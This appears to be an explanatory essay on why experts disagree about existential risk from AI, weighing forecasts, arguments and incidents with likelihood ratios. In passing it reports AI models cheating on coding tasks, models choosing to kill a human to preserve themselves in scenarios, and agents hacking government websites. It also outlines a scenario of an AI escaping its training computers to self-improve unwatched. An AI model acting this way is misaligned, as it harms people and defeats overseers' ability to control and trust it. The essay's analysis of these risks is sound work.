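Yann LeCun expects very capable AI to arrive gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards to each generation, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of such a system is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. In the models' analysis, their arguments conflict on seven points, five of which depend on whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two are whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether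 people's past success at finding countermeasures is relevant when a single failure could kill everyone. Information about either man's finances wouldn't help to answer any of these questions.

The study is limited to the reasons people gave on one podcast, and someone whose real motive was greed or trauma would also have given respectable reasons. For 76% of the conclusions, the models supplied at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against summaries that models had written and didn't check the later comparisons between speakers. The categories also overlap. The models classed the question about past countermeasures as factual, though it could just as well count as a forecast.

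### What eight weeks of argument changed

If the disagreement is mostly about forecasts and causes, people might reduce it by comparing their reasons carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with records of accurate prediction, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

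The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said their changes of mind weren't due to the project's arguments. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move someone from 0.12% to 20%.

Ignorance doesn't explain this disagreement very well. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments, which counts against the explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that people who worry less are less familiar with the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possibility, but perfectly honest people who start that far apart will also stay far apart if the evidence is weak. It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations to end this way. In *Reflections on adversarial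 collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars about their own collaborations, only about 34% clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

The project did better at identifying what the participants disagreed about. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried experts). They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. But the worried experts' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

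The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap between them. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if that happened, and the worried experts would worry less if it didn't. On most other questions the groups wanted different evidence. The worried experts cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and signs of AI seeking power.

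The worried experts were more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Such arguments can fail easily, since five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being right. But a commenter on the institute's report noticed that the worried experts had made the same point about survival, which they said "requires many things to go right". The sceptics had left this out of their summary of the worried experts' position. Multiplying probabilities doesn't favour either side until they agree on which outcome requires many conditions.

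### Whether a theory about unbuilt systems is evidence

Some disputes are about what may count as evidence. Koçak and colleagues examine podcast pairs in detail, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Andreessen says that arguments for extinction by AI contain nothing testable. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence of events in which an AI finds security holes in the computers that train it, escapes to the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching.

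In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a complaint similar to Andreessen's about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three run the AI company Mechanize and say their critics think its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious reason to dislike the book. But their complaint is about the book's evidence, which readers can check for themselves.

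Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems preferences that nobody intended, just as evolution produced humans who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral. The child will very probably come to agree. They also say the theory predicts nothing about existing systems, so no observation could count against it. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof.

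Yudkowsky and Soares claim some support for their theory from existing systems. They list six kinds of bad behaviour, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and models that chose to kill a human in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves. But they say friendly behaviour is very weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues think theories like this can fit any evidence.

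It can be reasonable to give a chatbot's bad behaviour more weight than its good behaviour. Suppose a chatbot would behave well in 99% of conversations if alignment is easy and in 95% if it is hard. A bad conversation then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of alignment being hard, while a good one has a ratio of 0.96, which is weak evidence that alignment is easy. But good conversations are much more common, so their weak evidence can add up. If conversations were independent, 99 good ones and one bad one would together favour easy alignment by about 12 to 1. They aren't independent, because the same training shapes all of them, so the real figure should be much closer to even. Each side ought to say how much bad behaviour it expects, because nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without those estimates.

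Barnett and colleagues compare people who distrust friendly AI to someone who suspects that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. The suspicion is silly because long experience shows that hardly any coworkers are poisoners, not because the cookies prove anything, since a poisoner would bring them too. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI.

A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum repost replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical instead of empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as a toy.

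This reply is right that reasoning can be evidence. An engineer can work out that a bridge would collapse without building it. But people trust the engineer's methods because they have worked for many other bridges, and theories of superintelligence have no such record. Suppose clever people would come up with a convincing argument that alignment is hard 90% of the time if it is hard and 60% of the time if it isn't. The argument's existence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise someone's credence that alignment is hard from 20% to 27%. Someone who then searches the argument seriously for flaws should lower that credence if they find one and raise it if they don't. Theory may be most useful for identifying experiments that would give a higher ratio.

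### Experiments on existing models

The value of an experiment depends on what the model would have done if it weren't dangerous. When a model chooses to kill someone in a made-up scenario, it may be trying to preserve itself, or it may be continuing the story the way such stories usually go. If a harmless model would make that choice nearly as often as a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Researchers can raise the ratio by removing hints from the scenario, rewriting the story, and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. If 50% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would still make that choice, the ratio is 5.

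Barnett and colleagues say that the bad behaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list is human rather than alien. For example, they say the chatbot Grok was imitating a real person when it called itself "MechaHitler". If they are right, the list doesn't support the theory that AI has alien drives. But another commenter pointed out that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because people have selfish preferences that others don't share. So an experiment can be good evidence about whether an AI's motives resemble ours without showing whether people could control it.

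They also point out that such behaviour is rare, and that chatbots have become much more controllable since GPT-1 because OpenAI released them, observed the problems and fixed them. This is good evidence that people can fix weak systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that too. They think the difficulty comes later, when an AI is strong enough to win any conflict and the safeguards have to work the first time. Successful repairs to chatbots are therefore only weak evidence about who is right. Barnett and colleagues' more relevant argument is that AI will pass through a long intermediate stage in which it can resist control in some situations but not others, and people can learn from what goes wrong.

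### One incident, several claims

Some incidents in 2026 look like that intermediate stage. According to the Los Angeles Times, the evaluation laboratory Transluce revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites.

Someone who expects a catastrophe can say that agents broke into places where they had no business, and that stronger agents will be harder to stop. Someone who expects AI to go well can say that the company had set up its experiments badly, that outsiders found the problem, and that engineers can now fix it. Both accounts fit the incident, which doesn't make it worthless as evidence, because it has a different likelihood ratio for different claims. These numbers are invented:

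| Claim | Chance of such an incident if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | The listener moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's safeguards don't reliably contain agents | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Today's alignment methods will fail on much more capable systems | 80% | 50% | 29% |
| People won't be able to recover from later failures | 70% | 70% | 20% |

People who call the incident alarming are often thinking about today's safeguards, while people who are unconcerned by it may be thinking about recovery. The two groups could accept every number in the table and still be arguing about different things.

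A news report of an incident also leaves out how many times agents did similar work without breaking into anything. One break-in per hundred tasks would be much worse than one per ten million, although even a tiny rate matters if a company runs enough agents.

It is particularly hard to estimate how likely such an incident would be if alignment methods were going to work on later systems. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, so a single probability isn't always the best way to express it. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others, where the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Similarly, if the 50% in the table could be anything from 30% to 80%, the incident should move the listener to somewhere between 20%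 and 40%. That range is more honest than 29%, and it still excludes both certainty of disaster and confidence that all is well.

### What a forecasting record is worth

People who have predicted AI's progress correctly so far might also be better judges of what comes next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in the summer and autumn of 2022. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

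However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had predicted on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. This is a reason to be suspicious when superforecasters predict that AI will advance slowly, but only a weak reason to doubt them about alignment, since a model can get better at mathematics without becoming harder to control.

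A good record over three years is also weak evidence of good judgement about 2100. If people with sound long-range judgement beat the average on short-range questions 60% of the time, and others do so 50% of the time, beating the average raises the odds that someone has sound long-range judgement by a factor of only 1.2. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030, but the institute leaves open how much anyone should then trust the winners about the rest of the century.

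### A check in January 2028

Valentine, who suggested that childhood trauma might be exaggerating the alarm on LessWrong, also proposed a test. If the world in January 2028 still looked much as it did in mid-2025, when he was writing, he thought people there should stop and reconsider.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of a calm 2028 is 97% if AI is not heading for catastrophe and 80% if it is, because the disaster may come later. Out of 1,000 such situations, AI is heading for catastrophe in 300, and 240 of those have a calm 2028. Of the other 700, 679 have a calm 2028. So if 2028 is calm, the listener should lower that estimate to 240 out of 919, or 26%.

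If the view instead implies a bolder prediction, with only a 30% chance of calm, then just 90 of the 300 situations are calm, and belief falls to 90 out of 769, or 12%. A 2028 that isn't calm would raise belief to 91%, compared with 74% in the first case.

Most of the people who replied to Valentine would probably place the danger after 2028, as most forecasts do. One said that waiting until 2028 made no sense on roughly 80% of the predictions people had registered. But someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, said he saw a 50% chance of the danger arriving by the end of 2028. If 2028 passes calmly, that should count more against his forecast than against theirs.

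Others objected that a calm 2028 would be evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, not about how dangerous it will be then. They are right, but a forecaster who gives this reply every year can never be proved wrong. Forecasters can prevent this by saying in advance how much of the danger falls in each period. Suppose the listener's 30% is for a catastrophe in the next ten years, with an equal chance in each year, and for simplicity that all ten years would be calm if the view is wrong. After five calm years, the listener's belief should fall to 18%, and after nine, to 4%. If the forecaster keeps moving the ten-year period forward instead, people can compare the new forecast with the original.

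The result also depends on who decides whether 2028 is calm. By the end of 2026, AI agents had already broken into websites, and the heads of two AI companies had warned the UN Security Council about losing control. A sceptic could call this calm because the AI systems hadn't killed anyone, while someone more worried could say it looked nothing like mid-2025. Valentine himself expected the situation to seem more and more dire whether or not it was, so general alarm in 2028 shouldn't count as evidence. The check needs a criterion that both sides accept beforehand, such as a certain number of deaths or a finding by an evaluator they both trust.

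### Evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker

Transluce's discovery shows why outside investigation helps. People didn't have to wait for OpenAI to report on its own agents, or guess what OpenAI would gain by reporting. Transluce's report is also more credible because Transluce has worked with OpenAI and so had some reason to stay quiet.

Investigators may be less independent when the company they are investigating picks them. Conrad Stosz, a former US official who now works at Transluce, has doubts about companies choosing their own evaluators. He also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which is drafting best practices for evaluators, and says even the forum has questions about what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman want. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI has no universal standards for safety testing, unlike restaurants,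 financial services or aviation. Without a standard, two evaluators can both call a system safe and mean different things.

A passed safety evaluation is weaker evidence if the company could try several evaluators and publish only the best result. Suppose each evaluator would pass 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. If a regulator assigns the evaluator, a pass is three times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If the company can try five evaluators whose mistakes are independent, a published pass is only 1.2 times as likely, even if all five are honest. Nobody has shown that AI companies do this, but they could remove the suspicion by letting someone else choose the evaluator or by committing in advance to publish every result.

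Published data also reduces the need for trust. Two of the three models that Koçak and colleagues used come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in how people see the debate. Koçak and colleagues published the prompts and the results for each pair, so a reader who suspects that the models favoured their makers can examine them. AI companies can't always publish their test results, since some would help criminals, but they can show those results to investigators who agree to keep the dangerous details secret.

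People should also record their predictions before the evidence arrives. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining events only after they happen, and the same standard applies to anyone who says companies will fix problems as they appear. If the break-ins of 2026 don't count against that view, its supporters should say what would. They might name a type of incident they expect to stop by a certain date, or a failure they think no company will let happen twice.

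Bets give people a reason to be accurate, whatever other motives they have. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed consequences. Even a bet on extinction can work if the sceptic pays first, since nobody could collect afterwards. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried person $1,000 today, and the worried person must repay a larger sum in 2040 if humanity is still here. Ignoring interest, a worried person who puts the chance of extinction by then at 20% should accept any repayment below $1,250, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% should accept any repayment above about $1,001. A repayment of $1,100 therefore looks like a good deal to both.

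People may refuse a long-term bet on AI outcomes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as doubting that a stranger will pay years later. Bets on nearer events, such as what METR will find by 2030, mostly avoid this problem. But a bet encourages honesty only if the stake is large compared with the speaker's other interests. A chief executive with billions of dollars in shares won't change what he says for $10,000, and listeners will learn more from his company's test logs.
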